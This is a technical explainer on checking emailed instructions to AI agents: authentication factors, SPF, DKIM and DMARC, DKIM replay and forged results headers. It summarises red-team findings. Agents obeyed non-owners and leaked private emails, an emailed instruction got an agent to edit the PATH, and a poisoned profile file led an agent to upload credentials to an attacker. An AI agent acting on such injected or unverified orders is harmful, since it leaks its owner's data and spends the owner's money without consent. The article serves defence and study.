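# Verifying emailed instructions to AI agents and confirming their high-risk actions

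## How an agent comes to take orders by email

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send mail, move money or run commands on a computer. It acts on the authority of a person, its owner. Some owners give their agent a mailbox and let incoming messages set it to work. An owner on a train can then forward an invoice for the agent to pay. Anyone else who knows the address can also write to the agent, so somebody has to decide which messages it should act on. Two older practices are relevant to that decision. Mail servers use email authentication to check what domain a message came from, and banks and login systems require confirmation before a risky action.

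### What the agent can do

A language model only produces text. The software around it detects when that text contains a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments. For example, a call to a payment tool might include a payee and an amount. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. A sentence in the input can therefore, in principle, trigger any action the tools allow.

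An agent that takes orders by email can have broad powers. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal assistant on one's own machine, and its developers write at length about its risks. The assistant can read and write files, use the network, send messages, and run any command in the shell, the operating system's text interface. Login credentials for services such as WhatsApp are stored in files on the same machine. According to an older edition of the security guide, the assistant by default ran shell commands for a single trusted operator without asking for approval, a choice the developers defended as deliberate. OpenClaw's *Security*, a newer overview, states that an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across chat services by default, so an emailed instruction can result in a WhatsApp message.

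In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, an account on the chat service Discord and, in most of the cases they report, an email account. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. They answered routine email without supervision and passed odd-looking messages to their owners over Discord.

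An incoming email can start an agent run with nobody at a keyboard. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a set-up in which Google notifies the framework of new mail and the framework starts a separate run for each message.

A command channel is any route by which a message can cause the agent to act. Email and chat are command channels, and so is a shared document or web page if the agent reads it and acts on what it finds there. Some channels are much easier to get into than others, but they often lead to the same tools. OpenClaw's developers warn that if several people can message one agent, each of them can steer the same set of permissions. The same reasoning applies to one person with several channels. If an owner guards the chat account carefully but lets anyone email the agent, anyone who sends an email has, in effect, the same powers as the owner has through chat. The developers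 say that most of the failures they see are "not fancy exploits" but cases where someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked.

### A message from Dana

Suppose Dana, whose address is dana@example.com, runs a small company and owns such an agent. The agent has a mailbox, a credential for the company's account at a payment service, and a shell on the server that hosts the company's product. One morning it receives a message that lists dana@example.com as its author. The message contains requests to pay an invoice of 4,800 USD to an account the agent has never paid before and to run a deployment script, which puts a new version of the software onto the live server.

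The agent could carry out the emailed instructions with two tool calls: a payment with a payee and an amount, and one shell command. It already has everything it needs for both. An invoice fraudster would ask for a payment to a new account, but so would Dana the first time she hires a new supplier, so the agent can't tell much from the content of the request about whether it is genuine.

At least four different stories could lie behind the message:

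- Dana wrote it.
- A stranger typed her address into the From header, the author address that a mail program shows to the reader and that a sender can set freely.
- Someone broke into Dana's mailbox and wrote from there.
- Dana forwarded a supplier's email without reading to the bottom, and the line about the script came with it.

### Three questions that look like one

A person who gets such a message from a boss tends to ask a single question, "is this legit?". For an agent it helps to split that up:

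1. Who sent this message?
2. May that person order this action?
3. Did that person approve this exact action, now?

It is tempting to think that a solid answer to one of these carries the others along. The recorded cases suggest otherwise.

Start with a sender whose identity nobody disputes. In the tests that Shapira and colleagues ran, a researcher who owned neither of two agents asked them to list directories, create and transfer files and run shell commands. They did most of it. Another non-owner pleaded an approaching deadline and asked a different agent for a table of recent email. He got the senders and subject lines of 124 messages, most of them nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine that were none of his business. Neither researcher had to pass for the owner. A perfect check of the sender would have returned the right name and changed nothing, because no enforced rule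 stated what a person with that name could order. (The study set out to find failures and not to measure how often they occur, so these cases prove that the thing can happen and no more.)

In the reverse case, the action is one the owner might routinely order, but the order comes from someone else. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that operated a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. It read an email with instructions to add a folder to the front of the system's PATH, the list of places where the computer looks for programs. The agent opened a terminal, edited the relevant settings file and activated the change. The folder belonged to the attacker, so a malicious program placed there under the name of a familiar command would run in place of the real one. Developers often edit the PATH, but the agent did not check who had written the email.

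An order can cause harm even when the sender is genuine and has permission to give it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, describes an attack in which the attacker first plants a web address in the profile file where the agent keeps facts about its owner. Later, the agent receives an ordinary request to sync a configuration file to "my backup location". It looks up the location, finds the attacker's address and uploads the owner's credentials to it. The agent still classed the upload as sensitive, but it treated the destination as one that the owner had authorized. An owner who makes that request is entitled to make it but has never agreed to send anything to that address. For Dana, the equivalent would be a real order to pay the usual supplier after someone has altered the account number on file.

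A message can also claim that its request has already been approved. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test in which one model wrote business emails aimed at an email assistant. Each email was to mention in passing that authorization already existed, without commanding the assistant to do anything. The assistant had standing instructions to judge for itself whether sending a reply was appropriate, without asking the user first. In Dana's case, the clause might read "as we agreed on Tuesday". Whoever wrote the email also wrote that clause, so it is no more reliable than the rest of the email. An agent can rely on an approval only if it reaches the agent's software by a route that the author of the request doesn't control.

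### Forged senders and hostile text

Spoofing means making a message appear to come from someone who did not send it. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how attackers spoof email by changing header fields such as the From address, so that the victim's mail program displays a false name. Three linked standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server catch many of these forgeries by checking the domain.

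Prompt injection is a different problem, in which the model follows text in the material an agent reads as if it were an instruction. Anyone may have written that text, even when the email's sender is genuine. If Dana forwards a supplier's invoice that contains a line telling the agent to run a script, the email really does come from Dana at example.com and passes every check on the sender. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that even an agent only its owner can message is open to this through the web pages, attachments and emails it reads.

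Shapira and colleagues think the weakness is structural. Instructions and data reach the model as tokens in the same context window, which they argue makes the two fundamentally indistinguishable. A system prompt can state that Dana is the owner, but the model cannot verify the claim. OpenClaw's developers are somewhat more hopeful about newer models. They cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only when the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. The developers also cite success rates above 80% against the best defenses once human attackers adapt to them. Even the lowest of these rates is a concern for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can easily send many messages. If each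 attempt were an independent draw at 0.5%, an attacker would succeed once every 200 emails on average.

Sender verification can help against spoofing. It helps against prompt injection only indirectly, because it limits who can put text in front of the model but not what the text contains. The design in OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger* addresses both problems. By default, the software checks the From address against a list of allowed senders and requires a DMARC pass before any model sees the message. It then hands even this verified mail to a restricted reader agent that has no shell, file or web tools. The developers suggest testing the setup by sending yourself an email with an instruction to follow a link and run a command, and confirming that you get back only a summary.

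With that arrangement, the agent would summarize Dana's message but make no payment and deploy nothing. That's safe, but if Dana did write the message, it's also fairly useless to her. An owner who wants the agent to act on email has to let some messages reach its tools, and has to decide what further proof the agent's software should require first.

### Proof of identity, and how much of it

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard on the subject, defines authentication as establishing that whoever is trying to get in controls the secrets that go with a claimed identity. This doesn't quite prove who the person is, because a thief who has the secrets would also pass. Authorization is the separate decision about what an authenticated identity may do. For an emailed instruction, authentication concerns who sent it, and authorization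 concerns whether the sender may give that order. Approval of an exact action requires both, plus a link between the approval and that action.

IDPro, an association of identity professionals, lists three kinds of authentication factor: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a smartphone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. The US standard has three levels of assurance, and the upper two require two different kinds of factor. Two passwords don't meet this requirement because both are things you know. A fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device.

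Requiring two factors helps when an attacker has to steal each one separately. The chance that an attacker gets both is the chance of getting the first, multiplied by the chance of getting the second *given that they already have the first*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting into Dana's mailbox and a 1 in 100 chance of getting her phone. If the two thefts are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if the second factor is a code sent to the same mailbox, anyone who has the mailbox also has the code, so the chance of getting both is 1 in 100. Dana then has to complete an extra step every time that does nothing to stop this attacker. Sending the code to her phone doesn't guarantee independence either, because a thief who takes the phone unlocked gets both factors if it also shows her email.

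In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story. To make sure, they asked the owner's Discord account, which replied "I am still me, your creator", and they accepted that as proof. But an impostor would have sent the same reply, so the check could not have detected a takeover. The agents were then reassured by each other's agreement, although both had relied on the same account.

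Asking Dana for two independent factors on every message would annoy her, and she would probably switch the checks off within the week. The usual compromise is step-up authentication, in which the system asks for stronger or fresher proof only when somebody requests something risky. A verified email might be enough to get a summary of tomorrow's calendar, while a payment to a new account would require a further check. In the US standard, step-up raises the assurance level of a whole login session, and the recommended limit on a session at the middle level is 24 hours. For an agent, the stronger proof should count only for the request that prompted it, because otherwise a proof Dana gave at nine in the morning could cover a payment that someone else requests at four.

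The further check can use out-of-band confirmation, which means approval over a separate route from the one the instruction used. In the US standard's version, the verifying system independently sends a short-lived secret to a device the person holds, to test that they have the device. If the request for 4,800 USD came by email, the confirmation request might go to an app on Dana's phone. If the email is forged, the prompt also alerts Dana that someone is using her name. But a code typed back from the phone proves only that someone has the phone, not that Dana saw the amount or the account number, or knew that the request involved a deployment script.

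So far the agent's software has none of this. It has only the text in the From header, which fits all four explanations of where the message came from equally well. Mail servers can reduce some of the uncertainty without bothering Dana by checking whether a message that shows her address has any real connection to example.com.

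## What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

A message from Dana to the agent passes through at least two servers, one that sends mail for example.com and one that receives mail for the agent. The receiving server can run SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks on the domain names attached to the message. SPF and DKIM each test a domain name that recipients don't normally see, and DMARC links those results to the visible From address.

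### Two sender addresses in one message

Say the agent's address is agent@inbox.example. When Dana presses send, her mail program hands the message to her company's outgoing server. That server looks up inbox.example in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, finds the machine that accepts mail for it and connects. The transfer follows SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending server transmits roughly this:

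```
EHLO mail.example.com
MAIL FROM:<dana@example.com>
RCPT TO:<agent@inbox.example>
DATA
From: Dana <dana@example.com>
To: agent@inbox.example
Subject: Invoice and deployment

Please pay the attached invoice for 4,800 USD and run the deploy script.
```

Dana's address appears twice. The one after MAIL FROM is the envelope sender, the return address where the receiving server sends a failure notice if it can't deliver the message. Everything below DATA is the message itself, including the From header, where the address appears again. A paper letter similarly has a return address on the envelope and a name on the letterhead, and the postal service doesn't compare the two.

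The two addresses can differ for legitimate reasons. A newsletter company that sends mail for a shop may put the shop's address in the From header and its own in the envelope, so that it receives the failure notices and can remove dead addresses from the mailing list. SMTP therefore doesn't require the addresses to match, and it doesn't check either one. Kitterman (2014) explains in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* that any machine that sends mail can use any domain name in these fields, so a stranger with a mail server can put dana@example.com in both.

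The message arrives in the agent's mailbox with its From header. The receiving server usually copies the envelope sender into a Return-Path header, which most mail programs hide.

### SPF checks the sending server

Kitterman's document, also known as RFC 7208, is the standard for SPF. The owner of a domain publishes a text record in DNS that lists the machines allowed to send mail for it. For Dana's company the record might be:

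```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mailhost.example -all
```

This lists one server by its IP address, adds whatever servers the hosting company mailhost.example has approved in its own record, and excludes everything else. When a message arrives, the receiving server goes through these steps:

1. It takes the domain from the envelope sender, here example.com, and notes the IP address of the machine at the other end of the connection.
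2. It asks DNS for the domain's text records and keeps those that begin with "v=spf1". If it finds none, the result is "none". If it finds two or more, the result is "permerror", because a domain may have only one.
3. It compares the connecting address with each term in the record, from left to right, and stops at the first match.
4. The sign in front of the matching term determines the result. A plus sign, or no sign, gives "pass". A minus sign gives "fail", a tilde gives "softfail" (the machine is probably not authorized) and a question mark gives "neutral". If nothing matches, the result is also "neutral".

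A connection from 192.0.2.10 matches the first address in the record, so the message passes. Suppose instead that a stranger connects from 203.0.113.50 and gives dana@example.com as the envelope sender. The first term doesn't match. For the second term, the server checks the address against mailhost.example's record, which doesn't cover it either. The last term, "all", matches every address, and its minus sign makes the result a fail. The record could never produce a definite fail without that ending, so Kitterman tells domain owners to include it if they want receivers to be able to reach that result.

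The seventh result is "temperror", for a temporary fault such as a DNS server that doesn't answer. Permerror also covers records that the server can't parse and records with more than ten terms that trigger DNS queries, which is the most the standard allows. A company that adds an "include" for each outside service, such as its mail host, payroll service and help desk, can exceed the limit without noticing, and then its genuine mail no longer passes.

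SPF depends on the address of the connecting machine, so it should be run during delivery. Kitterman warns that a later check has to extract the address from headers that may be deceptive, and that the domain's record may have changed in the meantime. Agent software that collects messages from a mailbox minutes later has no connection to inspect, so it has to rely on the result the receiving server recorded.

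SPF also doesn't check the From header. If the stranger puts his own domain in the envelope and Dana's in the From header, the receiving server looks up the SPF record for the stranger's domain.

### DKIM checks a signature

DKIM doesn't depend on the route a message takes. The sending domain attaches a cryptographic signature, and any server that later holds the message can check it. The standard is RFC 6376. In the words of Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a domain thereby claims "some responsibility" for the message. The signature travels in a header of its own, which on Dana's message might look like this, with the two long strings of characters replaced by descriptions:

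```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=example.com; s=mail2026;
    h=from:to:subject:date;
    bh=<hash of the body>; b=<signature>
```

The outgoing server at example.com produces it in four steps.

1. **Canonicalization.** Mail servers sometimes alter spacing or break long header lines differently, and a signature over the raw text would then fail for no good reason. The server therefore converts the message to a standard form before it computes anything. The "simple" form tolerates almost no changes. The "relaxed" form reduces each run of spaces to one, ignores spaces at the ends of lines and puts header names in lower case. The c= tag records the form used for the headers and then the form used for the body.
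2. **The body hash.** The server runs the body through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. It stores the fingerprint in the bh= tag.
3. **The signed header list.** The h= tag lists the headers that the signature will cover. The From header must be among them.
4. **The signature.** The server computes a second hash over the listed headers and the DKIM-Signature header itself, with the b= tag still empty. It signs this hash with a private key that only the domain should have, and puts the result in b=. Since the DKIM-Signature header contains the body hash, the signature protects the body as well.

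The d= tag gives the signing domain, and the s= tag gives a selector, a label that lets one domain keep several keys in use at once. The receiving server combines these into the name mail2026._domainkey.example.com and fetches the public key that example.com has published there in DNS. It hashes the body and checks whether the result matches bh=. Then it hashes the listed headers and uses the public key to test whether b= is a valid signature on them.

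If someone on the route changes 4,800 USD to 48,000 USD, the altered body gives a different hash and the check fails. If the attacker also replaces the bh= value with the hash of the altered body, the signature no longer matches the headers, and the attacker can't make a new signature for example.com without the private key.

A DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope or any headers missing from its h= list. A message can therefore still verify after someone resends it to a different recipient.

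The signing domain also doesn't have to match the domain in the From header. The newsletter company can use its own key to sign a message that lists the shop as its author. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separate who signed a message from who supposedly wrote it. A valid signature shows that some domain took responsibility for the message, and the reader has to check d= to see which.

### How a forgery passes both checks

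An attacker can impersonate Dana in a message that passes SPF and DKIM. He registers a domain, say invoice-post.example, and publishes a DKIM key and an SPF record that lists his server. Then he signs a message with his key and sends it to the agent, with billing@invoice-post.example as the envelope sender and dana@example.com in the From header.

The receiving server looks up the SPF record of invoice-post.example, finds the connecting address in it and records a pass. It then fetches the domain's DKIM key, finds that the signature is valid and records another pass. Both results are correct, because the attacker's server is authorized to send mail for the attacker's domain and nobody has altered the message since he signed it. The signature also covers the From header, but this shows only that Dana's name was already there when the attacker signed the message.

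DMARC closes this gap. Herr and Levine (2026) explain in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a bad actor can publish an SPF record for his own domain, and that a message can have a valid DKIM signature from any domain. Neither result is useful as evidence about the From header until somebody compares the authenticated domain with the one in that header.

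### Alignment

Herr and Levine's RFC 9989 has been the DMARC standard since 20 May 2026. It replaced RFC 7489, a 2015 document that was informational and not a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the SPF and DKIM standards. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), on the DMARC project's site, reports that the new version moved the protocol onto the IETF's standards track. Existing records still work, according to Zacholska-Majer (2026), who reviewed the changes for the email company EmailLabs.

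A message passes DMARC if the domain in its From header has a DMARC record and at least one of these holds:

- SPF passed, and the domain of the envelope sender is aligned with the domain in the From header.
- DKIM passed, and the domain in the d= tag is aligned with the domain in the From header.

DMARC needs only one aligned pass, and if a message has several DKIM signatures, any one of them can provide it. SPF can also check the server name in the EHLO line, but DMARC uses only the SPF result for the envelope sender.

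Alignment comes in two modes. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment requires only that they share an organizational domain, the highest name that is still under the same administration. For news.example.com that is example.com. It isn't .com, where anyone can register a name. The table uses the standard's own examples:

| Domain that SPF or DKIM verified | Domain in the From header | Relaxed mode | Strict mode |
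|---|---|---|---|
| news.example.com | news.example.com | aligned | aligned |
| foo.example.com | news.example.com | aligned | not aligned |
| foo.example.net | news.example.com | not aligned | not aligned |

Finding the organizational domain is hard because independent registrants can hold names under suffixes such as .co.uk, as well as under top-level domains. Receivers used to consult a static list of such suffixes. The 2026 standard replaces the list with the DNS Tree Walk, in which the receiving server looks for DMARC records at the domain and at the names above it.

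Relaxed mode is the default, and Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find it sufficient. Strict mode is worth considering for a domain whose mail can command an agent. Suppose Dana's company lets an outside newsletter service use the subdomain news.example.com. In relaxed mode, that service can sign a message as news.example.com, put dana@example.com in the From header, and pass DMARC. Strict mode prevents this unless the service also has a key or a server approved for example.com itself. However, any legitimate system that sends as example.com but authenticates as a subdomain would also fail in strict mode, so the company would need to find those systems before switching.

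### What the domain owner can request for failures

The DMARC record is another text entry in DNS, at the domain name with "_dmarc" in front of it. A strict one for Dana's company would be:

```
_dmarc.example.com   v=DMARC1; p=reject; adkim=s; aspf=s;
                     rua=mailto:reports@example.com
```

The adkim and aspf tags select strict alignment for DKIM and SPF. The rua tag gives an address for summary reports, from which a company can learn who is using its domain and which of its own systems are failing. The p tag is the policy, the owner's preference for messages that don't pass:

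- **none:** the owner expresses no preference. Companies typically start here while they read the reports and fix their own systems.
- **quarantine:** the owner considers such messages suspicious, though some may be valid. A receiver would usually put them in a spam folder.
- **reject:** the owner considers a failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid. A receiver that honors this refuses the message.

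DMARC's sp tag sets a separate policy for subdomains, and its np tag sets one for subdomains that don't exist, which a forger might otherwise invent.

The receiver does not have to follow the domain owner's policy. Herr and Levine describe the policy as one input into the receiver's own filtering, partly because some genuine mail fails the checks. Zacholska-Majer adds that the new standard discourages outright rejection of mail that arrives indirectly, for instance through a forwarder, and has receivers fall back to quarantine when they have no other information. An owner who publishes p=reject should therefore not assume that every forgery will stop at the server. Some may end up in a spam folder, so it is worth checking whether the agent is set to read that folder.

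### Reading the results

The receiving server records the results of its checks in a header called Authentication-Results. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (RFC 8601; Kucherawy, 2019) defines the format, so that mail programs and filters can use the results without repeating the checks. The header begins with the name of the server that did the checks. It then has one entry for each check, giving the method, the result and the name that the server tested.

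This is the relevant part of Dana's genuine message:

```
Return-Path: <dana@example.com>
Authentication-Results: mx.inbox.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=example.com;
    dkim=pass header.d=example.com header.s=mail2026;
    dmarc=pass header.from=example.com
From: Dana <dana@example.com>
```

The first line of the results names mx.inbox.example, the agent's own mail server. A sender can write a header with the same name, so software should accept only results that its own server added. On the next line, "smtp.mailfrom" is the domain of the envelope sender. The server looked up the SPF record for example.com and found the connecting machine in it. On the DKIM line, "header.d" and "header.s" are the signing domain and selector, and the signature was valid for example.com. On the last line, "header.from" is the domain in the From header. All three domains are the same, so the message passes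 DMARC, even in strict mode.

The forged message from the attacker's server comes with this:

```
Return-Path: <billing@invoice-post.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.inbox.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=invoice-post.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=invoice-post.example header.s=k1;
    dmarc=fail header.from=example.com
From: Dana <dana@example.com>
```

The same server checked this message. SPF and DKIM both passed, but for invoice-post.example. The From header contains example.com, which has a different organizational domain, so neither pass is aligned and DMARC fails. Neither check connects the message to Dana's company, but a person who opens it sees the same "Dana <dana@example.com>" as on the genuine one.

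A script that searches the header for "spf=pass" or "dkim=pass" would accept the forgery. Software has to read the DMARC entry and compare "header.from" with the domain it expects, because the attacker can easily pass all three checks by sending from his own domain.

If example.com had no DMARC record, the last entry would be "dmarc=none" for both the genuine message and the forged one. A careful program could still catch this forgery by comparing the domains on the SPF and DKIM lines with the From header. But it would be applying a rule that Dana's company never announced, and it couldn't tell whether the company had set up SPF and DKIM for all of its mail. It would be easier for the company to publish a DMARC record.

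### How many domains publish and enforce

An email can pass DMARC only if its domain has a DMARC record, and many domains still have none. Four surveys from 2026 give rather different figures, mostly because they cover different sets of domains. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks the adoption of internet standards, surveyed popular domains, apparently the top 100,000. Berezin, writing on the technical blog of the internet registry RIPE, used a list of the top million. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers almost 5.5 million. In the table, "Enforcing" means a policy of quarantine or reject. Some of the shares are calculated from the published numbers.

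| Survey | Domains covered | Have a DMARC record | Enforcing, of those with a record | Enforcing, of all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society | about 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Berezin | 1 million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

EasyDMARC and DMARCguard sell services in this area and have a commercial reason to emphasize the gap in enforcement, but their figures fit reasonably well with the other two. The share of domains that enforce falls as surveys include less popular domains, and Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern within a single survey. Of the domains with a record, 83.4% enforce in the top 1,000 and 57.4% between ranks 90,000 and 100,000. A small company like Dana's is probably not in any of these rankings and, judging by this trend, is less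 likely to enforce DMARC than the table shows.

In EasyDMARC's data, the share of domains publishing a DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. Berezin attributes much of the rise to requirements that Google and Yahoo introduced for bulk senders in 2024. A record with p=none satisfies those requirements, which may be why enforcement has lagged. In Berezin's data, the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points over thirty days, but that period is too short to establish a trend.

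The choice of mail provider also seems to affect whether a domain has a DMARC record. After adjusting for popularity, the Internet Society found records for 89.4% of the domains that receive their mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those on Google Workspace. These are correlations, and companies that pay for a large provider may be more careful in other ways too.

Enforcement matters less for an agent than these surveys suggest. A domain's policy influences what a mail server does with a failing message, but it doesn't change the result of the check. A forged message still gets "dmarc=fail" under p=none, and the agent's software can refuse to act on anything without a pass, whatever the policy. But the software can't get a pass from a domain with no DMARC record, and nearly half the domains in EasyDMARC's sample have none. Dana can fix this for example.com in an afternoon if her company's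 mail is simple, but she can't fix it for her suppliers.

### What a full pass proves

A DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain in that message. Herr and Levine note that the mechanisms don't validate the local part of the address, which is everything before the @ sign. In dana@example.com, they check "example.com" but not "dana".

Suppose a colleague, Bob, has an account on the same system. If the company's outgoing server lets him put dana@example.com in his From header, his message leaves from an approved machine with a valid signature and passes all three checks. Many mail systems prevent this, but that depends on how the company set up its server, which the recipient can't see. The recipient also can't see whether outside services that hold a key for example.com, such as a help desk or an invoicing tool, prevent it. At a public mailbox provider, where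 millions of strangers share one domain, a pass is useful only to the extent that the provider stops users from sending under each other's addresses.

Genuine messages sometimes fail these checks because someone forwarded them or because the company forgot to list a server. Herr and Levine therefore describe a failing message as "not necessarily associated" with the domain, rather than as forged. An agent that acts only on a pass will sometimes refuse a real order from Dana, and she'll have to send it again or confirm it another way. That inconvenience seems acceptable when the order is for 4,800 USD.

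A pass makes it much less likely that a stranger typed Dana's address into the From header, which is one of the four explanations for the message from dana@example.com. It doesn't help distinguish between the other three, because the message goes through the same server and gets the same signature whether Dana wrote it, Dana forwarded it without reading to the bottom, or someone who had broken into her mailbox sent it.

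## Messages that pass the checks but are not from the owner

Suppose example.com now publishes a strict DMARC record, and the agent's software ignores any message that fails to pass DMARC. An order that Dana never gave can still get through if two programs read the same header differently, or if a thief has Dana's password. A few lines of code can deal with the header problem, but no check on the message itself will stop a thief who can log in as Dana.

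### Programs that disagree about the sender

The receiving server extracts the sender's address from each message's From header to run DMARC, and a mail program extracts it again to display it. If the two programs extract different addresses, the server can verify the attacker's own address while the reader sees Dana's.

Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, looked for such disagreements. They searched the email standards for points that leave programmers a choice, wrote ambiguous test messages for each, and tried them on ten email providers and nineteen mail clients. They counted an attack only if the server accepted the sender as genuine and the client displayed the impersonated address. They found eighteen kinds of attack. At six of the ten providers, components inside the server disagreed, for example because the SPF component had checked one name and the DMARC component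 compared another. All ten were vulnerable to attacks that exploited disagreements between the server and at least one client.

In one of the simplest cases, a message has two From headers. The email standard allows exactly one, but 19 of the 29 servers and clients accepted more. Apple's iCloud server checked the first From header, and its web interface displayed the last.

These results are six years old, and some of the flaws have been fixed. Google fixed those behind two of the Gmail attacks as soon as it got the report, Zoho changed its servers, and Apple, Tutanota and Thunderbird said they were working on fixes. Microsoft dismissed the report because the attacks relied on social engineering, and Yahoo mistook it for a complaint about DNS settings. The 2026 DMARC standard (Herr and Levine) also has clearer rules. Validation normally stops if the From header contains no domain or more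 than one, although a receiver may still choose to continue when there are several. The same tests would have to be run again to find out how many of the eighteen attacks still work.

An agent adds another program that reads the address. Its software should refuse any message that doesn't have exactly one From header containing exactly one plain address, and should check that the address's domain matches the "header.from" value the server recorded. The provider Mail.ru told Chen and colleagues that it couldn't block every ambiguous address because too many valid messages have unusual headers. This is much less of a problem for an agent that takes instructions from only a few people.

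### Replaying a signed message

Suppose Dana copies the supplier on her order to pay 4,800 USD, which gives him a message with a valid example.com signature. A month later he sends it to the agent again from his own server. That server isn't in example.com's SPF record, but the DKIM signature still verifies and DMARC needs only one aligned pass, so the agent pays a second time.

This is called DKIM replay. The signature shows that example.com's server signed this text at some point, but not who the server was sending it to. The signature also stays valid however late the message arrives. The supplier could also resend to the agent an order that Dana had written to her bookkeeper.

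The agent's software can close most of this gap with three checks:

- **The recipient.** The To header should contain the agent's address, and the signature has to cover that header. This stops an order written only to the bookkeeper.
- **The time.** The software can refuse orders whose signed Date header is more than, say, a day old. DKIM also has optional tags for the time of signing and for an expiry time. A short limit will occasionally reject a genuine message that got stuck on the way.
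- **Earlier use.** The software should remember each order it has acted on and refuse a second copy. The Message-ID header, which is supposed to be unique to each message, looks like the obvious thing to store. But the signature on Dana's message covers only the From, To, Subject and Date headers, so a replayer could change the Message-ID without breaking it. It is safer to store the body hash together with the signed date, or to have the company's server sign the Message-ID too.

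If the time limit is one day, the software needs to store orders for only a little over a day, because the time check rejects anything older.

A replayer may also be able to change what a message appears to contain, because a domain has to sign only the From header. Chen and colleagues found that American Airlines signed no other header. They re-sent one of its emails to a Gmail account under an invented subject, and Gmail displayed the original text as an attachment. Some other companies used an optional length tag, l=, which limits the signature to the first part of the body, so anyone could add text after the signed part.

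The sending company can prevent both by signing all the important headers and leaving out the length tag. It should also list each header twice in the signature (oversigning), so that the signature fails if someone adds another header of the same name. Of the ten providers, only Yahoo oversigned in 2020, and Mail.ru had stopped because of compatibility problems. Dana can ask whoever runs her mail server to turn on oversigning. The agent's software can also check the DKIM-Signature header and reject signatures that have a length tag or don't cover the To, Subject and Date headers.

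The IETF is working on a replacement for DKIM that should make replay harder. The current draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), has the sending server sign the envelope sender and the envelope recipient along with the message. Each server that forwards the message adds another signature, which gives the receiver a chain of custody to compare with the actual delivery. A message doesn't fully verify if any signature is more than 14 days old when the message arrives, or is dated more than a day in the future. An earlier proposal, *Replay Resistant Authenticated Receiver Chain* (Chuang and Gondwana, 2024), suggested signing all the recipients, but it expired in August 2024.

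The draft is mainly aimed at spammers who get a reputable provider to sign one message and then send it to many people. A large mail provider can spot this by counting copies with the same hashes. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that counting doesn't help a system that sees only one replayed message, which is all an attacker needs to send to an agent. The signed recipient would help Dana more, because an order addressed to her bookkeeper would no longer verify if the supplier simply resent it to the agent. Even under DKIM2, though, 14 days is a long time for a payment order to stay valid, and the agent's software would still need to keep its own record of the messages it has already handled.

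### Results headers that the sender wrote

A stranger could add a fake Authentication-Results header, with "dmarc=pass header.from=example.com", to a forged email before sending it. The agent's mail server then adds its own header with "dmarc=fail", so the message has both. Software that searches for any header with a pass will find the fake one.

Only the agent's own mail server handled the connection and ran the checks for this delivery, so only its results header is useful as evidence. Software can look for the server's name, mx.inbox.example, at the start of the header, but the stranger can copy that name. The mail server therefore has to delete any incoming results header that already contains its name. Dana can test this by sending the agent a harmless message with a made-up results header and looking at what arrives. If the server never adds a results header, the software shouldn't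 trust any it finds.

Even the genuine header includes text the sender chose, because it repeats the domain names that the server tested. Chen and colleagues found that certain punctuation marks in a domain name could make a server's DMARC component misread where the name ended, and that five of the ten providers were vulnerable. Agent software that reads the header with a simple text search could make the same mistake. It should use a proper parser and reject domain names containing anything but letters, digits, hyphens and dots. A cleaner solution, which the study also recommends, would be for mail servers to give clients the results through a separate command, outside the message, where a sender can't write anything.

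### Forwarding and mailing lists

Automatic forwarding causes the opposite problem by making Dana's genuine orders fail the checks. An owner who is tired of refused orders may then loosen the rules and weaken security.

Suppose the agent also has the address agent@example.com, and the server at Dana's company relays everything sent there to the mailbox at inbox.example. When a supplier writes to that address, inbox.example receives the message from the company's server, which isn't in the supplier's SPF record. SPF therefore fails unless the relay puts its own address in the envelope, and then the domain that SPF checks no longer matches the From header. The supplier's DKIM signature usually survives, so the message can still pass DMARC. For this reason, Herr and Levine forbid domains that publish p=reject from relying on SPF alone.

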